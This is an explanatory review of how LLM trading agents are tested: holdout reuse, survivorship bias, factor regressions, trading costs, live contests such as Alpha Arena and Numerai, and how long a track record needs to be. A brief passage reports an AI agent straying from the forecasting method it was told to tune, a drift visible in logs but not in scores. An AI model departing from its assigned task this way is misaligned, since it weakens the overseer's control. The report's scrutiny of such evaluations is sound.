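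The test problem was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. A plain average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Claude Opus 4.6 ran three separate searches, 661 experiments in all, on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agent's workspace could not have contained it. The table gives each final method's typical error as a fraction of the plain average's error, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

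| Search | Experiments | Search period | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three searches seemed to succeed, but one produced a method worse than the plain average. The second search kept much of its advantage. With only 36 quarters in the holdout, however, neither improvement is statistically significant.

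Shin also scored earlier versions from each search, and the scores show that an improvement on the search data may not carry over to the holdout. Near the end of the third search, the agent blended in a second forecasting method, which lowered the relative error from 0.869 to 0.808 on the search data but raised it from 1.020 to 1.089 on the holdout. In the second search, a late addition that corrected for the most recent error lowered the relative error on both, from 0.869 to 0.510 on the search data and from 0.990 to 0.811 on the holdout.

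Shin told the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. All three searches drifted away from the assigned method, which was visible in the log but not in the scores. The evaluator could check that a script used only past data, but not whether it was still the kind of method Shin had asked for.

Shin calls the holdout a guardrail, not a proof, partly because the model's training data may include text about 2017–2025. Shin also warns that a holdout becomes part of the search if researchers consult it repeatedly and revise the method. Even without another experiment, a central bank that adopts the second method because it did best of the three on 2017–2025 has used those years to choose it, and would need later data for a fair estimate of its accuracy.

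### One market history for every project

The main practical objection to single-use data is that there is only one market history. Even if a new project tests on its 2022–2025 holdout only once, thousands of other people have already studied those years and published what worked.

Even within one firm, the held-out data can be used many times if each project gets one look. Suppose 20 teams each test one worthless strategy on the same four held-out years, and each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Any team whose strategy passes will then report that it survived a strict single-use holdout.

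A shared count of looks helps with this part of the problem. If the firm expects 20 looks, it can require each strategy to pass at the 0.25% significance level instead of 5%. Over four years of held-out data, a strategy then needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4 instead of 0.8, and most good strategies would fail. The firm also can't count the looks that outsiders took before it began counting.

Careful studies also reuse years. Gencay evaluated the second search, on exchange-traded funds, over 2017–2025, the same years the first search had used for design and evaluation. In Zhang's system, opening a six-month holdout marks those months as used only for the candidate being tested. The researcher could still test another candidate on the same months, already knowing how a similar trade did in them.

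Testing on a different market is common but provides less new evidence than it seems to. When Zhang repeated a version of the SPY trade on QQQ, it failed the same condition by a similar amount. Both trades had their worst weeks in the discovery data during the same three periods (April 2024, August to September 2024, and March to April 2025). The two funds hold many of the same companies, so the second test largely repeated the first. A wider check was more useful. After seeing the results, Zhang noticed a difference between two kinds of options, tested it on eight new markets, and found that it did not hold up.

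Researchers can also save a holdout for later when its result could not change their decision. In one of Zhang's campaigns on chart patterns, every rule had already lost money in validation, so Zhang left the holdout unread for a later project.

The objection weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Earlier looks at the data mostly steer people and models towards ideas that did well in those years, so a strategy that still fails there has little to recommend it. A strategy that passes may have done so partly because of those looks, and it can be tested without their influence only on data from after the researcher fixed the rule.

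*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* shows how to use an old holdout to find ideas and new data to test them. The study had two validation periods and a final test, with 139 days of test data, and none of its registered strategies made money after costs. The paper also reports a pattern found afterwards, that the models' predictions worked almost entirely on days when companies reported earnings. For one model, the correlation with returns on those days was 0.125, 0.106 and 0.134 in the three periods, compared with 0.013 for the other events in the test.

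The researchers looked for the pattern after seeing all three periods, and they state that such findings "support no claim", even though the three figures are similar. They registered two of these findings as hypotheses for a forward test on new data. Even if the earnings pattern holds in that test, it may not be worth much to a trader. For another model, the correlation on earnings days was 0.238 with the price move before the market opened and only 0.034 with the move after the open.

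## Published trading agents tested over longer periods and against simple benchmarks

The developers of the best-known trading agents tested them on a few months of prices for a handful of famous shares. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list the original tests: six months and five shares for FinMem, six months and six shares for FinAgent, eight months and eight shares for FinCon, and three months and three shares for TradingAgents. A few developers ran longer tests on more shares. The test of MarketSenseAI 2.0, for example, covered 100 shares over two years.

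The researchers built a backtesting system called FINSABER to see how language-model trading agents perform over about two decades. They re-tested FinMem, which keeps a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent, which also reads price charts. They took only the share-selection method from FinCon, whose code is not public.

### The original test, repeated

The first test used four of FinMem's original shares and its original dates, October 2022 to April 2023. The table compares the Sharpe ratios that FinMem's developers reported with those from the rerun.

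| Share | FinMem, as reported | FinMem rerun, GPT-4o | FinMem rerun, GPT-4o-mini | Holding the share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | −0.97 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | 0.79 | −0.55 | 0.97 |

FinMem's reported ratios are all higher than those from holding the shares. In the rerun, FinMem beat holding on three shares with GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model, and on only one with GPT-4o. The standard error of a ratio measured over six months is about 1.4, so neither the original result nor the rerun is strong evidence about FinMem's ability.

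Li, Kim and colleagues also point out that FinMem's ratio on Microsoft fell from 1.44 to −1.25 when the test ran two months longer. But they took the second figure from the FinCon paper, which reports its own run of FinMem, so the difference may come from how each team ran the agent as well as from the extra two months.

### Two decades and more than 100 companies

The main test covered 2004 to 2024 in one-year windows. At the start of each window, a selection method picked a few companies from the S&P 500 as it stood on that date, so the pool included companies that later left the stock market. The agents could learn from up to two years of earlier data and then traded each company's shares separately for a year.

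The researchers selected shares in four ways. Over the whole period, they selected 91 different companies at random, 84 as recent winners, 63 for low volatility, and 80 by FinCon's method, which favours shares that have high Sharpe ratios and don't move together.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, random shares | Annual return, random shares | Sharpe ratio, recent winners | Annual return, recent winners |
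|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buying and holding | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA forecasts | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| Moving-average rule | −0.30 | 0.4% | −0.25 | 2.1% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a price from its recent changes. Each figure in the table is an average of results for individual shares, so the Sharpe ratios are lower than they would be for a diversified portfolio, but this affects every strategy in the table.

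Both agents had lower Sharpe ratios than holding the same shares. The gap was wider for low-volatility shares, where the ratio was 0.70 for holding and 0.24 for FinAgent. FinAgent earned the highest annual return on recent winners, but with large swings. The differences from holding are statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because shares traded in the same year tend to rise and fall together.

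Not all of the older methods did better, as the moving-average rule did about as badly as FinMem. ARIMA stands out partly because it was the best of about a dozen alternatives. Buying and holding is the fairer comparison because it was the obvious benchmark before anyone saw the results.

The long test used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models. The model's training data covers most of the test years, but as Li, Kim and colleagues argue, any outcomes it had memorized should have helped the agents.

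### Rising and falling markets

The researchers also grouped the years by the S&P 500's return. They called a year a bull market if the index gained at least 20% and a bear market if it lost at least 20%.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, bull years | Sharpe ratio, bear years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buying and holding | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the agents are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when prices fall. The claim about rising prices rests on several years, but the claim about falling prices rests only on 2008, the one bear market in the period by this definition. The index lost slightly less than 20% in 2022, so that year doesn't qualify.

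By contrast, Wang found in 2022 that all six models studied lost less than the market on average, mainly because they kept about half their money in cash.

Newer models have also done poorly when they write a fixed strategy instead of making each trade. In Quant-Arena, Qian and colleagues tested 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort on 2024 data for Chinese shares. Thirteen made money, but only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat an equal investment in all the shares, returning 18.4% against 17.1%. At one point it had fallen 35.9% from its peak. The strategies' returns included trading costs and the benchmark's did not, and most strategies kept less than half their money in shares in a rising year.

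Quant-Arena also shows why a good information coefficient may not lead to a profit. Most of the strategies ranked shares somewhat better than chance, but their coefficients had almost no relation to their returns (a rank correlation of 0.09). The coefficient measures the ranking of all 3,042 shares, while the portfolio bought only the top 75. For six of the nine models, the shares ranked just below the top group did better than the top group.

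### Survivorship bias

FINSABER's use of past index lists guards against survivorship bias, the error that results from testing only on companies that survived. Suppose ten companies start at $100 a share:

| Number of companies | Price at start | Price after 2 years | Price after 5 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | $100 | $130 | $180 |
| 2 | $100 | $110 | $120 |
| 2 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| 2 | $100 | $50 | $0 |

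One share of each company costs $1,000 in total at the start, and the shares are worth $1,160 after five years, a gain of 16%. A list of companies that still exist includes only the first eight. Their shares cost $800 and also end at $1,160, so a backtest using that list shows a gain of 45%.

Comparing a strategy with a benchmark built from the same list doesn't solve the problem, because leaving out failed companies can make a worse strategy look far better than the benchmark. For example, a rule might buy any share that has halved after two years and hold it for the next three. With all ten companies included, two of its four purchases double and two become worthless, so it breaks even, while holding all ten over those three years gains 23%. On the list of survivors, the rule buys only the two that recover and gains 100%, compared with 38% for holding every company on the list.

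Omitting companies that left the market can lower measured returns as well as raise them, because many left when another company bought them, often at a price above the last market price.

Older studies cited by Li, Kim and colleagues estimate that survivorship bias adds 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year to measured returns. Picking famous shares can add far more, as it did with Wang's list of today's largest companies. Tesla, Amazon and Netflix are popular test cases because their shares did so well.

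### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

An agent can also beat the market by taking more risk or favouring one kind of company. A factor regression extends the one-factor split between alpha and beta to several such exposures. Using three factors, it fits this equation to a year of daily returns:

agent's return − risk-free return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + noise

- *Market* is the return of the S&P 500 minus the risk-free return.
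- *Size* is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500.
- *Growth* is the return of the Nasdaq-100, which holds many technology companies, minus that of the S&P 500.

Each b is the beta coefficient for one factor, with the others held constant.

Suppose an agent gains 30% in a year by holding volatile technology shares. The S&P 500 gains 16% and the risk-free return is 4%. The agent seems to have beaten the market by 14 points. The regression divides the 26 points above the risk-free return as follows, ignoring compounding:

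| Part | Coefficient | Factor's return | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Market | 1.2 | +12% | +14.4 |
| Size | −0.1 | −8% | +0.8 |
| Growth | 0.8 | +12% | +9.6 |
| Alpha | – | – | +1.2 |
| Total | | | +26.0 |

An investor could have earned almost the same return with index funds and a little borrowing. The remaining 1.2 points could easily be luck, since the standard error of one year's alpha is often several points.

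### What the agents in Wang's benchmark earned

Wang applied this kind of regression, with momentum as a fourth factor, to 91 runs of six small and mid-size models. The runs covered a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. No run had a statistically significant alpha.

This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 points a year. An agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to pass. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents are unlikely to have had a large shared edge.

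In the typical run, the four factors accounted for 78% of the total absolute size of the return's components. Wang also compared each purchase and sale with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector. The agents' average rank among the random choices was 54 out of 100, compared with the 50 expected if they had no skill. Seven runs ranked above 95 and six ranked below 5, slightly more than chance would produce at each end.

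All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with favourable headlines, but the news score had almost no correlation with the following week's returns. When two of the models traded without headlines, their returns did not measurably change.

Market timing hurt the agents in 2020. On average they held 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Because the regression gives each run a single market coefficient for the whole year, some of the negative alpha in 2020 may reflect bad timing rather than a poor choice of shares.

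A trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than the average for any model. But it was the best of five simple rules. The other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and four of the six models did better than all of them. Rankings among the models are also uncertain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points.

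The agents were better at following instructions. When prompted to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of its money in stocks by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 percentage points. The study therefore recommends using agents to carry out a strategy that already has evidence behind it.

### A significant alpha from one hundred simulated investors

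A regression can also show alpha when there may be no skill. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Steven Edwards had GPT-4o play 100 investors with different philosophies, such as value, momentum and ethical investing. Each simulated investor picked 50 US shares, and the 50 most popular picks formed a portfolio weighted by company size.

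The test covered 561 trading days starting in January 2024, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. The portfolio returned 29.5% a year, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. Edwards ran a six-factor regression that included the market, company size and momentum, and found an alpha of about 10% a year, 3.27 standard errors above zero.

The 100 personalities contributed very little. A single neutral request to the same model produced a portfolio that shared 92% of its companies with theirs. The model seems to have named the companies the media discussed most, many of which were large technology companies whose shares rose sharply during the artificial intelligence boom.

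None of the six factors is specific to large technology companies. If such companies returned 20 points a year more than the factors predict, any portfolio with half its money in them would show an alpha of 10 points, even if its owner had picked them for their fame. At 3.27 standard errors, the result is unlikely to come from daily noise alone. But all 561 days came from one period, so the result can't show whether the same companies would do well in another.

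Edwards considers the technology rally the most likely explanation but says that one market cycle can't settle the question. Adding a technology factor to the regression would test this explanation more directly. However, a factor built from the same 50 shares would remove all the alpha, whether or not choosing those shares took skill.

### What frequent trading costs

Factor regressions use the backtest's returns, so they also omit any trading costs the backtest left out. Commissions are the easiest to include. Traders also pay part of the spread between buying and selling prices. Xue cites a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom in which dealers who make no profit must still charge a spread, because some customers know more than they do.

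Large orders also move the price against the trader. Wang estimates this price impact as the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of average daily trading volume. A $20,000 order in a stock that trades $200 million a day is 0.01% of the volume. With daily volatility of 2%, the impact is 2% × √0.0001, or 0.02%.

Consider an agent with $1 million that holds $500,000 of shares and bets against another $500,000 of shares by borrowing and selling them. It replaces half of its positions every day, so it trades $1 million a day, or $252 million a year. Each basis point of trading cost takes 2.5% of the account every year. The table assumes a commission of 0.5 basis points, 1.5 basis points for crossing half the spread, the price impact just calculated, a fee of 1% a year for borrowed shares, and $20 a day for the language model. It also assumes that orders grow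 in proportion to the account.

| Cost per year, as a share of the account | $100,000 account | $1 million account | $10 million account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commissions | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Spread | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Price impact | 1.6% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| Borrowing shares | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model fees | 5.0% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Total | 12.2% | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| Left from a 15% return before costs | 2.8% | 3.9% | −6.5% |

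A backtest without costs would show 15% in all three cases. Model fees matter most for the small account, and price impact turns the profit into a loss for the large one.

One of Wang's news signals shows the same problem with real data. GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of each day's headlines had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked shares changed every day, and trading costs of only 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have erased the gain.

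FinMem also traded much more than FinAgent in FINSABER, and its commissions were five to nine times as large in relative terms. FinAgent had higher model fees, at $198 in one of the four selection tests compared with $32 for FinMem. Li, Kim and colleagues suggest subtracting such fees from an agent's returns.

### How the literature reports itself

Several reviews have counted how often published papers address these problems. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025. Look-ahead bias was mentioned in 26.8% of them and survivorship bias in 1.2% (two papers). The sample covers language models in finance generally, so some of the papers may have had no backtest where these biases could arise. The percentages also count only mentions, so they don't show how many papers avoided either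 bias.

Xia and colleagues looked only at systems that produce trades. The 80 systems in their survey consist of an original group of 19 and a later group of 61, and the two look very different:

| What the paper reports | Original 19 | Later 61 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Division of data by time | 2 | 48 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 |
| Which companies were eligible, or how it handled survivorship | 1 | 47 |
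| How and when orders were filled | 11 | 36 |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the groups, despite the apparent rapid improvement. They found the original papers in several databases and the later ones in a single online archive. They also checked a sample of their coding for the original papers, but coded the later ones only once.

In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) review 30 studies selected from 68 candidates. They gave a study full marks for an item, such as trading costs or the timing of orders, only if a reader could reconstruct it or test its effect. They conclude that papers generally describe the design of their agents more clearly than the assumptions behind their results. According to *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, a later version of the review omits the counts for each item until its authors have validated them, so the conclusion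 comes without percentages.

The most detailed counts come from *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, whose list of papers and questions was set before the reading began. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 63% compared the agent with holding the shares or an index, but only 9% estimated trading costs from market data. The median test lasted 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period may have overlapped the model's training data, and 50 of those did nothing to control for it. Language models coded the papers, and a second pass disagreed with the first on about one in ten answers to the more subjective questions. The author sells research tools in this field, but has published every coded answer with a supporting quotation.

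Missing controls matter more in some papers than in others. A researcher studying whether several agents can divide up the work of a trading firm may need only a short backtest to show that the software runs. *The Alpha Illusion*, a 2026 paper quoted in harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, criticizes profit claims but says that the collection of agent designs "has real research value". It objects to presenting results from such prototypes as evidence that an agent is ready to trade.

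*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to 18 studies. It examines what evidence each kind of investment claim requires and does not try to decide whether the agents are profitable. There is also some evidence that authors don't always emphasize profits. Only 15 of the 75 papers in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* stated a Sharpe ratio for their method in the abstract or conclusion, though many gave one elsewhere.

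Even a modest claim about a prototype needs a fair comparison. For example, a three-point rise in an agent's return after adding memory, measured in one run, would be smaller than the typical difference Wang found between two runs of an unchanged agent.

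## Live trading and the length of record needed

A live test, or forward test, runs a finished agent or strategy on prices that don't exist when the test begins. A bug therefore can't leak future prices into a decision, and the language model can't have seen the outcome in its training data. *Time Travel is Cheating* (2025) introduced DeepFund, a live benchmark for fund management, to keep memorized outcomes from affecting the results.

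A live test with real money also replaces assumed trading costs with actual ones. A live profit can still come from luck or from a market that happened to suit the strategy. When many agents take part, the winner is again the best of many trials.

### Two seasons of Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, the best-known live contest. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same instructions and the latest prices every two or three minutes, but no news. The models could bet on price rises or falls and borrow money to enlarge their positions.

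Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review of both Alpha Arena seasons, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* agree on the two winners but not on the size of the losses. They may have recorded the accounts at different times.

| Model | Return, Sina | Return from closing balance, ForkLog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
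| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

Around 27 October, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and found that about 10% of random traders did as well as the best model at that point. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. By the end, none of the models had done better than chance, compared with the random traders in Ross's simulation.

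Nof1 is open about the short period and the small sample, and reports that rankings varied between its own trial runs.

The latest completed round, Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had $10,000 in each of four contests: a baseline, one with strict limits on losses, one that showed rivals' results, and one that allowed more leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made money and that the whole portfolio lost about a third of its value.

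Grok 4.20 won the contest that showed models their rivals' results, with a return of 34.59%. According to Aigazine, it also made 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% in the other three, so it held four of the six profitable accounts. If the six profits had fallen on the 32 accounts at random, the chance of any model making money in all four contests would be about 0.3%. But Grok's four accounts traded the same few assets in the same fortnight, so they probably made many of the same bets, and the result is much less surprising than that figure suggests. Trading less may also have helped Grok, which placed 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt.

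Season 1.5 also tested the earlier winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, a second time. Shortly after it closed, Qwen's accounts averaged $5,953 and DeepSeek's $5,940, losses of about 40%. Grok 4.20's accounts averaged $11,139, but Grok 4.20 had not had a similar second test by late November 2026 because Season 2 had not started.

### Currency trading in Hong Kong and other contests

*Testing AI in the Real World*, a release from the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a longer comparison. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded live for six weeks from April 2026. They traded major currencies, precious metals and the S&P index, with the same data, tools and leverage settings. The release does not state whether the accounts held real money.

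Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, and Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite also did well. In one passage of the release, Kimi has the strongest return, which contradicts the rest of the release. GPT-5.4 and GLM roughly broke even, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax had larger losses, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with a loss of 15.1%. The three most profitable models made 500 to 800 trades each, while DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 and Grok made about 200.

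Luck could produce a spread this wide. Among ten unskilled traders, the average gap between the best and worst returns is about 3.1 standard deviations. The observed gap was 25 percentage points, so a standard deviation of about 8 points over six weeks would explain it. That is equivalent to about 24% a year, which is not unusual for trading with borrowed money.

ThinkAdvisor also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 market contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. With several entrants, a profitable winner is weak evidence of skill.

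But public contests may understate what agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the entrants lack the research and trading systems of a large hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in magis's *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that successful traders also have a reason to keep quiet, though he finds the public results so far "indistinguishable from random".

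### Validation and live scores at Numerai

The hedge fund Numerai runs a tournament in which people predict share returns from data that hides the companies' names. NumeraiAgentBench's *How It Works* describes a benchmark that enters coding agents in this tournament. The market score for each round arrives about 20 days later.

NumeraiAgentBench's *Activity Feed* (2026) follows two versions of the coding agent Claude Code. One, called L3, starts with only an objective and access to the tournament. The other, L4, also runs continuously. Their validation scores rose steeply, but the round summaries from mid-March to 8 May 2026 give almost no live results:

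| Agent and model | Validation correlation | Live result |
|---|---:|---|
| L3, version 13 | about 0.027 | contribution score "persistently negative" |
| L3, version 14f | 0.035 | none given |
| L3, version 22 | 0.086 | none given |
| L4, about 2,450 models combined | 0.100 | none given |

The contribution score measures what an agent's predictions add to those of Numerai's benchmark models. A negative score can occur alongside a positive correlation, so it doesn't prove L3's predictions were worthless. The period may also have been difficult, since Numerai's *BENCHMARK_MODELS* page lists one-year losses of 2.3% to 16.0% for several of the fund's baseline models.

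L4's search gives a reason to doubt its validation score of 0.100. The agent trained thousands of models and kept those that raised the combined score. It found that random seeds from 17761 to 17779 worked well for one prediction target but produced nothing useful for five others. A seed is an arbitrary number that starts a model's training and contains no information about share prices, so the good results on that one target were most likely due to luck on the validation data.

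Live operation also exposed problems that a validation score can't measure. L3 failed to submit a valid prediction in ten rounds in a row, from 27 April to 8 May. L4 had to submit a simpler, equally weighted set of models in at least one round because the expected inputs didn't match. A good live score for that round would not have confirmed the validation score of 0.100, which came from a different combination of models.

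NumeraiAgentBench also gives each agent an immediate provisional score for speed, reliability, code quality and breadth of research. L4 had a provisional score of 0.920 in March, before it had a final score. The provisional score makes up 40% of the final score, so L4 would get about 0.37 out of 1 even if its tournament results scored zero.

### How many years a Sharpe ratio needs

The t-statistic of a Sharpe ratio is the number of standard errors between the ratio and zero. For an annualised ratio, it is roughly:

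t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

Researchers commonly require a t-statistic of at least 2. Gencay's figure of eleven years for a true ratio of 0.6 comes from solving 0.6 × √years = 2. With an eleven-year record, such a strategy will still fall below 2 about half the time by chance. It needs a record about twice as long for an 80% chance of reaching 2.

| True Sharpe ratio | Expected t after three months | Time until expected t is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of passing |
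|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 11 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 11 months |

A three-month contest therefore can't confirm a true ratio of 1, which many investors would be glad to have. An agent with that ratio has a 31% chance of losing money over three months. At a true ratio of 3, the chance of a loss falls to 7%, but the expected t-statistic is still only 1.5.

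Now suppose 20 unskilled agents enter. Over three months, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 2, and the luckiest of the 20 should be about 1.9 standard errors above zero, with a measured ratio of 3.8. If its returns have a volatility of 40% a year, it gains about 38% in three months. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 3 would beat all 19 unskilled rivals only about 38% of the time.

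Short live tests are much better at disproving extravagant claims than modest ones. If the Sharpe ratio of 21 that Nunchi reported were real, one month of trading should give a t-statistic of about 6. A month with no profit would therefore be strong evidence against that ratio, but almost no evidence against a claimed ratio of 1.

When a language model makes every trade, the record may also end before it is long enough. Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena began 17 days after Season 1 ended, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nof1 found that small changes to the prompt altered how the models traded, so a new prompt arguably starts a new record. A fixed strategy avoids this problem because its code can run unchanged for years.

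### Independent bets shorten the wait

Suppose a strategy wins or loses the same amount on each bet and wins 52% of the time. Its average profit per bet is 0.04 times the stake, with a standard deviation of almost exactly one stake. After n bets, the expected t-statistic is 0.04 × √n, so it takes 2,500 bets to reach 2.

A strategy that makes one bet per trading day needs about ten years to reach that number, while one that makes ten independent bets a day needs about one year. The rule based on years still holds, because spreading the same money over ten independent bets raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.63 to 2.0. AQuA has this advantage because it makes thirty-minute forecasts for many shares. If its walk-forward ratio of 2.00 is real, a year of live trading should produce a t-statistic of about 2.

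Correlated positions add much less. If every pair among k positions has correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent bets:

effective number of bets = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

| Ten positions a day, correlation between each pair | Effective number of bets a day | Years to an expected t of 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.1 |

Major cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between each pair of Alpha Arena's six coins were 0.8, betting on all six to rise would be equivalent to making 1.2 independent bets.

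Making decisions more often doesn't add evidence if the position stays the same. In Nof1's worked example, Claude bought bitcoin worth about 6.5 times its account and kept the position through 443 consecutive evaluations over nearly 16 hours. The trade made about $1,800, but the 443 decisions amount to one bet on bitcoin.

Forecasting contests can collect independent outcomes faster than trading accounts. ThinkAdvisor reports that in a benchmark by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the benchmark's best result so far. With hundreds of companies, a contest could soon distinguish such a rate from coin-flipping, though always guessing the more common direction would be a fairer baseline. Even a correct forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

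### From paper trading to larger sums

Confirming a profit takes years, so it makes sense to begin with questions that take less live trading to answer. The periods below are examples for a strategy that trades daily.

| Stage | Evidence it adds | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Paper trading, 1–3 months | Whether the data arrives on time and the code makes the intended trades | An unexplained difference from the backtest |
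| Small capital, 3–12 months | Actual prices, fees and borrowing costs | Costs above a set limit, or a set loss |
| Larger capital, in steps over several years | The effect of larger orders on prices, and a longer record of profit | Costs rising faster than expected, or a set loss |

Paper trading uses live prices but no money. The most useful check is to save each day's orders and later run the backtest over the same days. If the two sets of orders differ, the backtest may be using data that arrived late or was later corrected, or the live program may have a bug. This check doesn't depend on whether the strategy makes money, so it can find an error within days. It would also have caught L4's switch to a simpler set of models.

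Paper trading uses an assumed price for each trade. Trading a small real account shows the actual price, and it gives a clear estimate of costs much sooner than of profits. If the gap between the expected and actual price has a standard deviation of 20 basis points per trade, 400 independent trades measure the average cost to within about 1 basis point. But small orders provide little information about the price impact of larger ones. Under the square-root rule Wang used, an order four times as large has twice the impact per dollar traded, so traders need to measure costs again each time they increase capital.

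The investor should write down the stopping rules before the first trade, because without them it is easy to excuse each loss as bad luck. One such rule ends trading after a loss of 10% of the starting capital. If the strategies have a volatility of 10% a year, this rule would stop about 62% of the worthless ones within four years, but also about 13% of those with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. It limits losses but doesn't reliably separate the two groups.

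Rules for adding money also need fixed dates for checking the record. A worthless strategy has about a 2% chance of showing a t-statistic above 2 at a single check, and about a 7% chance of doing so at least once in five evenly spaced checks. If someone changes the strategy after a loss, the new version needs its own record, because the old record came from different rules.

### When an edge fades before anyone can confirm it

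Waiting for a long record is risky because other traders may discover the same pattern or the market may change. In *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, Küçükoğlu (2026) warns that trading costs and changing market conditions can make a real pattern unprofitable.

Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and halves every two years. The expected t-statistic of its full record peaks at about 1.1 after three and a half years and then falls, because each new year adds more noise than evidence. Even though the strategy made money, no length of record would be expected to confirm it with a t-statistic of 2. A strategy that starts at 3 and fades at the same rate should reach that level in about six months.

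An investor who always waits for a t-statistic of 2 will therefore miss most modest edges that fade this quickly. Held-out years can shorten the wait by counting towards the record alongside live years, if they are free of leaks and were not used to choose the strategy.

Trading a small amount while the evidence builds up is a reasonable compromise, since it earns something if the edge is real and loses little if it isn't. When a good backtest is followed by a poor year of live trading, the edge may have faded or may never have existed. The results can look the same in both cases, so fading is a convenient excuse for a strategy that never worked. Checking whether the live orders match the backtest can rule out some errors, but it can't show whether the edge ever existed.
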